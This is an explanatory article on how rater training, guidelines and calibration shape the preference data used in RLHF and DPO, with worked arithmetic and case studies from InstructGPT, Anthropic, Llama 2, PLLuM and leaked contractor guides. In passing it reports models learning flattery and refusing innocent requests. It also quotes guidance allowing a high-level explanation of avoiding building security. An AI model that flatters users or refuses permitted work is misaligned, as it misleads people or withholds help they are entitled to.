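# How rater training and calibration shape what preference data teaches AI models

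## How does a rater's choice become part of a model?

Companies that build language models pay people, usually called raters or annotators, to read a prompt and two model answers and pick the better one. These choices are called preference data, and the company trains the model on them. Before a rater's choices count, the company has normally selected the rater, provided written guidelines on what makes one answer better than another, set a trial task, and run calibration, which is practice and discussion to help different raters apply the guidelines the same way. Each of these steps can change which answers raters prefer, and therefore what the model learns to write.

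The best-known way of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. It is now one of several methods used after a model's initial training on internet text. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes two others. In instruction tuning, the model imitates good answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Preference data matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, tact, how much to hedge, and whether to tell someone that their business plan is bad. Sensible people disagree about these things, so a lot has to be settled in the guidelines.

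### From a choice to a score

The standard recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked batches of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

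From those pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second language model whose last layer puts out a single number for any prompt and answer. That number is the answer's score. Choices and scores are tied together by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The formula also works in reverse. If a share P of raters prefers A, the matching gap, rA − rB, is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), called the "log odds". Lambert calls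 the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook.

Developers rarely ask a hundred raters about the same pair. To save money, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by a single contractor, so the data don't include a percentage for each pair. They do include many similar pairs, and if raters choose the gentler answer in six out of ten of them, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the one that corresponds to a 60% preference.

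Much of the information in a rater's judgment is lost when it becomes training data. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Some early projects had raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the mark to win or lose for training. Only one number remains, and in *Lecture 8* Lambert lists honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen among the things it combines.

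### From the score to the model

Raters take no part in the next stage. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If nothing limits this training, it exaggerates small preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. Even if the reward model captures this split perfectly, a language model trained only to maximise the score will always give the first answer.

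Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The weight of the penalty is a number called β (beta): a large β holds the model close to its starting point, a small one lets the scores dominate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this trade-off. The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. For any two answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

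new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((rA − rB)/β)

Substituting the Bradley-Terry gap into that rule shows that the model's new odds are its old odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, an 80% majority among raters becomes 99.9999% in the model. Slocum and colleagues regard this amplification as a defect and propose a different penalty, as do Xiao and colleagues. For rater training, this means that which side of 50% the raters fall on matters much more than the size of their majority. The rule describes the endpoint of ideal training, which real runs may not reach, so its figures are a better guide to the direction of change than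 to its size.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims for the same result without a separate reward model. Because scores determine how far the odds move, a movement in the odds implies a difference in scores, so the language model can serve as its own reward model. DPO puts this implied difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Changes in raters' choices matter just as much under DPO, because those choices are still the only source of the scores.

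The rater can also be a language model, which a developer prompts to read two answers and name the better one. It usually works from written criteria, which serve the same purpose as the guidelines for human raters, and its choices go through the same arithmetic as theirs. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models.

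### A changed standard and a random slip

Suppose a user shares an essay that rests on a factual mistake and asks a model what it thinks. Raters compare two answers, one that reassures the user without mentioning the mistake and one that bluntly corrects it. Without guidance, 60% of raters pick the reassuring answer. After the company adds a guideline against flattery, 30% of the same raters pick it. These percentages are invented for illustration.

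When raters choose the reassuring answer 60% of the time, its reward advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.41. At 30%, it is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. With β = 0.5, which changes the model less than most settings do, and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, training on choices made before the guideline multiplies the odds of reassurance by exp(0.41/0.5), about 2.25. The model then gives the reassuring answer 69% of the time. Adding the guideline, one sentence in a document that users never see, lowers the multiplier to about 0.18 and the share to about 16%.

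Random error, by contrast, can weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer, but tiredness or misplaced clicks flip one choice in five. The answer keeps 80% of its 70 points (56) and gains 20% of the other answer's 30 (6), so it appears to win 62% of the time. In log-odds, the gap shrinks from +0.85 to +0.49 but stays positive.

| Case | Raters choosing the answer | Reward gap | Model's share, β = 0.5 | Model's share, β = 0.1 |
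|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring answer, no guideline | 60% | +0.41 | 69% | 98% |
| Reassuring answer, guideline against flattery | 30% | −0.85 | 16% | 0.02% |
| Answer with a true 70% majority, no error | 70% | +0.85 | 84% | 99.98% |
| Same answer, one choice in five flipped | 62% | +0.49 | 73% | 99.3% |

At β = 0.1, which is nearer to practice, the slips hardly touch the model, while the guideline all but removes reassuring answers.

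Randomly flipping a fraction ε of choices multiplies every percentage's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the data are coin tosses, and a model can learn nothing from them. Below that, more data help, and a developer who knows ε can correct for the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that makes this correction, and gives 5% to 20% as the usual range of ε. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that for many uses a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, and that a model that fits noisy choices well can still do this with high probability. No comparable correction exists for a change in the raters' standard. After the guideline against flattery, 30% accurately describes what these raters now choose, and whether they should choose that way depends on whether the guideline is right.

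Real slips are less regular than this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models them as depending on the content and on the particular pair of answers. If the resulting errors favor one kind of answer, they can reverse a majority, just as a guideline can. For example, suppose 70% of raters would prefer the shorter of two answers if they read both with care, but haste makes them pick the longer one in 40% of those cases, and never the other way round. The shorter answer then wins only 42% of the time.

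It is also hard to say how much of the noise in preference data is error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a large public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, at 39%, about double the top of the usual range. If raters made errors at that rate on every prompt, two of them would agree only 52% of the time, but Slocum and colleagues cite 63% agreement for the same collection. Most of the difference disappears if the noise is concentrated on ambiguous prompts, where the 2026 paper finds more disagreement. However, when raters disagree on an ambiguous prompt, it is doubtful that anyone has made a mistake.

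### What agreement measures

Nobody can observe a rater's true preference, so developers track how often raters agree. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, was about 73% for the InstructGPT raters.

Raw agreement flatters raters, because two people who guess will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

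kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30% of the utterances as statements and the other 40%, so by chance they would both say "statement" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and both say "request" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. When pairs of answers are in random order, each side wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and InstructGPT's 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

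Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It suits rating projects because it works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with graded scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095 because both use one of the two labels most of the time and would often match by chance.

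None of these measures can distinguish mistakes from real differences of opinion. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if they shared one standard and each made mistakes on about 16% of items, or if nobody made mistakes but opinion on every pair split 84 to 16. Artstein and Poesio add that two observers can agree perfectly and both be wrong because they share a prejudice.

### Three ways to change the data

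Rater training and calibration can alter preference data through three effects, which people often run together under the word "quality".

The first change is that raters make fewer errors. They read more carefully, misclick less and stop misunderstanding the task, so their choices come closer to what they would pick on reflection. If the errors were random, removing them enlarges the majorities without reversing any, so the 62% in the example goes back up to 70%.

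When the standard changes, the same people, working just as carefully, judge by a different rule, as they did after the guideline against flattery. InstructGPT may be a real example. It hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues, who built it, suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

Changing the set of raters can also change the preference data, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the reassuring answer and 40 prefer the correction. A qualification test passes all 40 who prefer the correction but only 17 of the other 60. Of the 57 who remain, about 30% prefer reassurance. The reward gap is about −0.85, as it was after the guideline, and the trained model would come out the same.

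The chance that two raters agree rises to 58% in all three cases, from 53% when the slips are removed and from 52% with either the guideline or the qualification test. A project manager who saw only the agreement rate could correctly report in each case that the raters had become more consistent, but would not know whether they had become more careful, had adopted a new rule, or had lost the colleagues who disagreed with them. Real projects also seldom change one thing at a time. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions, and asked the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

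## How are raters chosen, taught and checked?

OpenAI's way of managing raters grew out of an earlier attempt that went wrong. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that raters would prefer. The raters preferred summaries that copied heavily from the original, so the model learned to copy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the summaries had seemed good to the raters but fairly poor to the researchers.

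In their own project, which used Reddit posts, the researchers closed the gap by getting the raters to judge summaries as they did. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. So when they call their data high-quality, they mainly mean that the raters chose what the researchers would have chosen.

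### Learning the researchers' standard

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same and talked through the disagreements before writing guidelines for a larger group. They found this group through the freelancing website Upwork and two firms that supply raters, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters received paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some items, they learned which summary the researchers had picked, and why, right after making their own choice. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

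The guidelines listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with more weight on those near the top. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. According to the guidelines, raters would learn how to do this "through practice and feedback on our website". The guidelines therefore leave out a good part of the standard, which raters learned from corrections.

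Once the main work started, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. Other raters also judged between 10% and 20% of each rater's items. The researchers used this overlap to compute agreement and to show raters where they had differed from others. They also ran a chat room and office hours, occasionally discussed disagreements with raters on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

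Raters' habits can shift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison in most batches, a summary from an early model against one written by a person, and tracked how often raters preferred each. The rates stayed about constant. This is some reassurance, but the rates would also stay constant if two shifts cancelled out, such as a growing dislike of errors and a growing preference for polished writing.

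On one subset of comparisons, the trained raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so trained raters seem to have agreed with a given researcher about as often as another researcher would. It is hard to tell how much of this agreement came from training, because Stiennon and colleagues give no figure for the same raters before training, and some of those who disagreed most had been let go. Discussion clearly has a large effect, at least among researchers, whose agreement rose to about 95% after they had discussed a set of comparisons with each other.

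They also tried leaving out the remaining raters who agreed with them least, but the reward model got no better at predicting preferences. This suggests that a project can keep raising its agreement rate after the model has stopped benefiting. It doesn't show that the first round of selection was useless, because the worst raters had already gone by then.

### Tests of agreement, and a test of writing

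Ouyang and colleagues kept most of this routine for InstructGPT, but their prompts were much more varied, and some were offensive or political. They therefore tested candidates before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own decisions. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The law prevented OpenAI from hiring by demographic group, so the researchers used this question to assemble a team with varied knowledge. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing, but the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice.

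A mark of 75% is more demanding than it sounds, because researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other slightly less often than that. So did the InstructGPT raters once they started work, though raters hired without the test agreed a little more often, at 77%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a candidate could miss the mark by disagreeing on items that would also have divided the researchers.

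Meta set a higher standard for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*, candidates first took a timed test of grammar, reading and writing. In the next test, on sensitive topics and ranking, they had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of answers. They then graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and had to share the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%) to pass. The final test was a writing exercise. Given how often OpenAI's researchers disagreed with each other, a pass mark of 87% seems realistic only for questions that have a fairly clear answer, or that Meta's team thought had one.

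Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, because its researchers wanted to test a training method rather than define the terms (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They used crowd raters, people from a general online labour pool, chiefly US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Each rater chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at every turn and picked the better one, or the more harmful one if the task was to provoke the model into behaving badly. The researchers read samples of these conversations and kept the raters whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They chose raters this way because writing was easier to check than judgement, and they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good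 judges of answers.

Bai and colleagues never filtered raters by agreement. When they later compared raters' choices with researchers' on about 320 comparisons, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 77% agreement in OpenAI's summarisation project. Judging an open conversation depends far more on taste than judging a summary of a few dozen words, so OpenAI's rater training may not explain the difference. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model predicted raters' choices less well on them than on the rest of the data.

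In the same 320 comparisons, the largest reward model, trained only on raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This suggests that much of the disagreement between raters and researchers was random error, because a model trained on tens of thousands of choices averages such errors out, whereas it would have learned a consistent difference in standards.

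Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking. But roughly 20 MTurk workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers vetted only this group. Raters received one firm instruction, that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links.

PLLuM, a family of Polish language models that six research institutions built with government money, was among the stricter projects in choosing raters. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) describe a two-stage selection in *PLLuM*. First, outside applicants rated answers, corrected faulty ones, wrote better ones and justified their low marks. Then everyone, including the institutions' own staff, completed a pilot round of 100 reference items, whose answers the project had fixed in advance. Raters received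 individual reports on their mistakes and discussed difficult cases in groups. Only those whose agreement with the expert labels reached the project's threshold went on to real work.

A pilot like this both trains raters and selects them, so we can't tell from the agreement rate afterwards how much each contributed. Raters near the threshold also pass or fail partly by luck. Kocoń and colleagues don't report the threshold, but suppose it were 75%. A rater who would agree with the experts on 75% of all possible items could easily score anywhere from 67% to 83% on a set of 100.

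Only raters from NASK, one of the six institutions, could judge controversial and toxic prompts, after extra training in ethics and safety. One purpose was to spare outside raters distressing material, which seems a good reason. But the restriction also means that the preference data on Poland's most contested questions, roughly 10,000 examples, record the judgements of people attached to a single institute.

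*PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos and colleagues, 2025) gives a second account of the same project, with 70 participants, 31 of them from an agency. That would make 56% of them internal, whereas Kocoń and colleagues put the internal share at about 40%. The two figures may cover different tasks or periods, but both descriptions were written after the event as summaries, and small details in them may not be exact.

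| | OpenAI summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 | PLLuM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Upwork and Scale; about 40 people | Mostly MTurk, some Upwork | Project staff and outside raters; about 70 people |
| Test | Speed and agreement with researchers | Agreement with researchers; writing on sensitive prompts | Spot checks of raters' own writing | Application tasks, then 100 reference items |
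| Guidelines | Six weighted qualities, with examples | Detailed; priorities changed for evaluation | Brief; key terms left to raters | Detailed for each task; fact-checking required |
| Feedback | Researchers' choices and reasons; chat, calls | Introductory training; chat room | Chat channel and email, largely about pay and problems | Individual reports; group debriefings |
| Monitoring | 10–20% shared items; drift check | Agreement between raters | Agreement measured afterwards | Shared test items; senior reviewers' spot checks |
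| Agreement | 77% with researchers on a subset; 72% between raters | 73% between raters | 63% with researchers | No figure given with the procedure |
| Raters per item | Usually one | Usually one | One, the person in the conversation | One per scored answer, so two per pair |

### How many people judge each item

The last row of the table matters because when only one person judges each comparison, nobody can outvote a mistake, and whatever that person learned in training goes straight into the data. On items that several raters had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still mostly used one rater, because they could cover three times as many comparisons for the same money.

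If each rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and their disagreements were independent, the majority vote of three raters would agree with the researchers 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 of the time, or 81%. The actual figure was only 77%, so raters must have tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items. Perhaps these were close calls, or perhaps the raters shared a preference that the researchers lacked. Adding raters helps correct isolated mistakes but does little about a shared preference, which is one reason to train raters as well as add more of them.

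NVIDIA has spent more of its budget on repeated judgements. Its first HelpSteer dataset, as Seweryn and colleagues describe it, involved 200 raters and more than 37,000 samples, each scored on five qualities. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least three raters scored every answer in the successor dataset, and up to two more were added when the first three scores were far apart. Researchers can see where raters disagree only if items have more than one judgement.

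Calibration can matter even when every rater has sound judgement, as in PLLuM's scoring task. Two raters each scored one of two answers to the same prompt on seven qualities, from truthfulness to conciseness, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. Suppose a strict rater gives the better answer 3.9 and a lenient rater gives the worse answer 4.3. The worse answer wins, although neither rater would have chosen it if they had seen both. This can't happen in the project's ranking task, because one person orders all four answers and their strictness doesn't affect the order. Only about 4% of the preference pairs in the version that Kocoń and colleagues describe came from scores. Seweryn and colleagues also report that the team later examined pairs with tied averages and either improved or removed winning answers that scored below 4.5. Neither step would catch the case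 above if the lenient rater had given 4.5 instead of 4.3.

### An order of priorities that changed

While InstructGPT's raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain the change by saying that these two were what they really cared about.

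Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take with another medicine. One answer gives a clear, complete schedule that includes a wrong dose. The other is accurate but gives little more than the maximum dose and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. The first answer might well win under the training rule, unless the rater decides that a wrong dose is no help, but it should lose under the evaluation rule. The evaluation guidelines let a much more helpful answer win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but this exception did not cover high-stakes matters such as medical advice.

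The researchers made this difference because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not decided how to do that. Different uses carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent questions. They left refusals for later work and trained a model that mostly did what users asked, which they describe as perhaps its greatest limitation.

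The change is easy to miss because the long excerpt from the guidelines in the paper's appendix is the evaluation version. Anyone who took it for the rule behind the training data would get the priorities backwards. OpenAI hired the same team of contractors for both jobs, so this is a documented case of a project changing its standard while keeping its raters. The paper does not measure the effect, because nobody had the raters judge the same pairs under both rules and counted how many choices changed. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the data. The researchers also made smaller changes to the guidelines during the project, whenever they found them confusing or inconsistent, so even the training data were collected under several versions.

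### On the job

Published procedures describe what the organisers intended and measured, but the evidence on how raters worked day to day is patchier.

The researchers do discuss the influence of pay. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay hourly, than on MTurk, where workers are paid by the task. But MTurk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. So although Bai and colleagues hoped for varied, thoughtful conversations, most of their data came from people who earned more by hurrying. They did raise pay when raters told them that some of the models were slow to respond.

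OpenAI surveyed the InstructGPT raters about the job. Those who replied mostly enjoyed it, thought the pay was fair and liked how much the researchers communicated with them, though some found the work repetitive. Only 19 people answered, about half the team, and all of them had passed the company's selection. The survey is decent evidence that a small, closely managed team can be content, but weak evidence about the much larger workforces that came later.

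Seweryn and colleagues report that ranking four long answers tired and overloaded raters, who began to favour whichever answer came first or last. The team then randomised the order, let raters switch between tasks, and chose prompts that led to shorter answers. Judgements became more consistent, partly because these changes left fewer difficult questions in the ranking data. Raters could also skip items, up to 40% of them in the ranking task, which probably skewed the data further towards questions that are easy to judge. They had to check facts against reliable sources, and the guidelines encouraged them to reject anything they could not check quickly.

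Varsha Bansal's 2025 investigation for the Guardian, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, describes people who assess Google's models through a contractor, GlobalLogic. Some said they had 10 or 15 minutes per task to read, check and rate long answers, sometimes on subjects they knew nothing about. When two raters disagreed, they had to meet and reach a consensus. One rater said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer.

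In a project's statistics, that meeting would look like successful calibration. It resembles the discussions that brought OpenAI's researchers to 95% agreement, except that these raters were being timed and some were more confident than others. Interviews like these can show that something happened to particular people, but not how common it was or whether the ratings became less accurate. Google says the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, they would be evaluation data, not training data.

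A rater who is short of time can also ask a chatbot which answer is better. PLLuM's guidelines forbade raters from using any language model to check facts or assess an answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of the MTurk workers given a summarising task had used a language model to do it. That figure may not hold for rating, because a chatbot saves far more effort in writing a summary than in clicking on one of two answers.

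If raters do use chatbots, the usual checks may make their work look better than it is. Two people who paste the same pair of answers into the same chatbot will often get the same verdict, which raises their agreement. They may also do well on reference items, since a good model can often predict which answer the project's leaders would prefer. The developer would then be paying for human judgement but getting an AI's, without having chosen the model or written its criteria. Stiennon and colleagues' practice of making raters write down their reading of each summary leaves more evidence of how they judged than a click does, although a chatbot can write that too.

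Even a careful rater who works alone may choose differently depending on how the choice will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make such proposals. Across five experiments, these participants rejected more unfair offers than the others did, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. They did so even when they would never face the AI they were training. Many kept rejecting unfair offers in a second session, after learning that their choices would no longer train an AI.

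The experiment can show that knowing about the training caused the change, which a company's paper or a newspaper interview could not, because some participants knew and others did not. However, the result may not carry over from a game about money to a choice between two pieces of text. A player who rejects an offer loses money, while a rater loses nothing by picking the more high-minded answer, so the pull towards setting a good example could be stronger in rating work. It could also be weaker, because raters judge hundreds of items and stop thinking about the purpose. Preference data can't show which, since practically every rater knows what the ratings are for. That knowledge does mean raters may already be applying a standard for how an AI ought to behave, different from what they would want for themselves, before they see the guidelines.

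## What do guidelines tell raters to prefer, and what do they leave open?

Guidelines often leave out what the company wants a rater's judgement for. A rater may find a joke about priests harmless but suspect that the company would rather its model didn't tell it, and whether she should pick the joke depends on that purpose. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that raters can do three different jobs, and that the people running projects often mix them up without noticing.

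Coyne calls one of these jobs extension. The designers don't have time to judge every case, so the rater answers as they would. In this job she should reject the joke, and if she picks it, the designers can overrule her without argument, because her task was to apply their view.

A rater can also supply evidence that the designers lack, so her disagreement should make them think again. She might know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. Or she might provide evidence of what the public thinks, either because she judges other people's reactions well or because her own reaction counts as one response in a representative sample.

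The remaining job is to exercise authority. A representative group decides how the model ought to behave, much as a small legislature would, and the designers follow its decision even where they think it mistaken. Signing up on a freelancing website does not give people this authority. Coyne thinks it requires a random or representative selection of people and a company that agrees to be bound by their decisions.

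The rater's click looks the same in every case, but the right guidelines differ. The questions in the table follow Coyne's examples.

| The rater's job | Who should do it | A suitable question | What disagreement among raters means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Somebody has misread the designers |
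| Give evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is wrong, possibly the designers |
| Give evidence of public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Opinion is divided, and the split is worth recording |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to give this answer? | A dispute that needs a fair rule, such as a majority vote |

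Paul Röttger and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2022, for datasets on subjective matters such as hate speech. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters put their own views aside and apply one standard, while under descriptive guidelines they give their own views so that researchers can see how they differ. Extension calls for prescriptive guidelines, and authority for descriptive ones. Factual questions fit neither very well, because the guidelines should be strict about how a rater checks a claim but leave the conclusion to her.

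The checks that projects run on raters also suit some jobs better than others. Reference items make sense for extension, where the designers already have the correct answer, and agreement rates make sense for both extension and facts. But in a project meant to learn what the public thinks, dropping raters who disagree with the researchers removes some of the opinions the project was set up to measure.

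### Which job did the raters think they had?

Coyne classes OpenAI's summarisation project and InstructGPT as extension, and the InstructGPT researchers likewise wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's 2022 project, which let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, looks to Coyne like a search for evidence. Coyne's examples of authority are research proposals such as jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups' judgements count and in what proportion.

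Jury learning seems an odd example, since a developer who picks the jury keeps most of the power. Coyne replies to such objections that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it makes the company's later conduct decisive, because raters have authority only if the company would train on a result it disliked.

Even a project with a clear purpose can fail to convey it to raters. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters, in one of their overall instructions, to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could take this as a question about OpenAI's policy, her own values or what society accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of raters think the company would reject the joke about priests, but only 30% would reject it themselves. If half of them answer for the company and half for themselves, 60%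 of the choices go against the joke. That figure describes neither the company's policy nor the raters' taste, and the reward model can't detect that the choices answer two different questions.

Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The explanation is plausible, but Coyne does not test it. A simple test would be to give two matched groups of raters the same pairs, with "which fits our policy?" at the top of the screen for one group and "which do you prefer?" for the other.

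Other criticisms in the paper seem too strict. For example, Coyne finds it inconsistent that OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with its researchers and also asked which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. But Coyne allows an exception for designers who themselves want to follow an outside standard. Researchers who want the model to avoid slurs they have never heard of would fit that exception well, and they would need raters who share their general aims and know things they don't.

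A company can also misdescribe the raters' job to the public. If it keeps only raters who agree with its staff, but presents its model's behaviour as the judgement of independent people, some of the responsibility for a harmful answer appears to pass to the raters, which Coyne compares to laundering.

### What leaked guidelines contain

Companies seldom publish the guidelines they give raters, so much of what outsiders know about recent ones comes from leaks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, describes the instruction guides, Slack channels and rating system that OpenAI's contractors use. Hundreds of these contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, write down what they think the user wants in each one, then rate and criticise a set of answers. Cox says the purpose is to improve ChatGPT's responses, which could mean the ratings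 are used as preference data, for evaluation, or both.

One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors also steer the model away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that an over-agreeable earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to several suicides.

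The rules on posing as human cover individual phrases. According to Patel (2026), in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, the model may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". If a user writes that her mother has just died, and two answers differ only in whether they include "I know what that's like", many people would find the answer with the phrase kinder. Without the rule, raters could easily prefer that answer, but under the rule they should choose the other one.

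The instruction to be "appropriately warm" settles much less. Two sentences of condolence may seem gushing to one rater and cold to another, and both can say they followed the guide. The guidelines are therefore prescriptive about whether the model may claim a life of its own and close to descriptive about how much sympathy it should show, though the rating screen may not show this difference.

Patel also reports that the reviewers flag only obvious factual errors, although the guide's definition of an excellent response includes accuracy. A model trained on these ratings alone would receive no penalty for a subtle mistake in a pleasant answer. Patel infers that other teams check accuracy. If so, OpenAI's approach roughly matches Coyne's recommendation to collect judgements of separate qualities from separate groups of people.

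One reviewer told 404 Media that the work was "very rote", and that the rules kept changing and often clashed. This is one person's account, but rules against sounding human could plausibly conflict with a request for warmth. OpenAI's reply to Cox dealt with privacy. It said it filters out personal information before contractors see the conversations, and acknowledged that the filter can miss some.

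Surge AI's safety guidelines cover where to draw the line on dangerous or offensive requests. Surge hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The magazine Inc. uncovered the guidelines, and Futurism gives several examples from them. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda on others. If asked for a good joke about gay people, it should provide one that is not insulting and puts nobody at risk. Without that second instruction, many cautious raters would prefer a refusal, since refusing always looks safe.

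The guidance on break-ins limits how much detail the chatbot may give. The chatbot should not answer someone who asks how to break into an office building, but it may give a high-level explanation of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. A rater must decide whether an answer that mentions the loading dock at night is still high-level.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", though it was last updated in July 2024. The company said the examples were deliberately provocative because a model has to learn to recognize danger. The document is therefore good evidence of how a large supplier drafts such rules, but it does little to show that any particular model learned from them.

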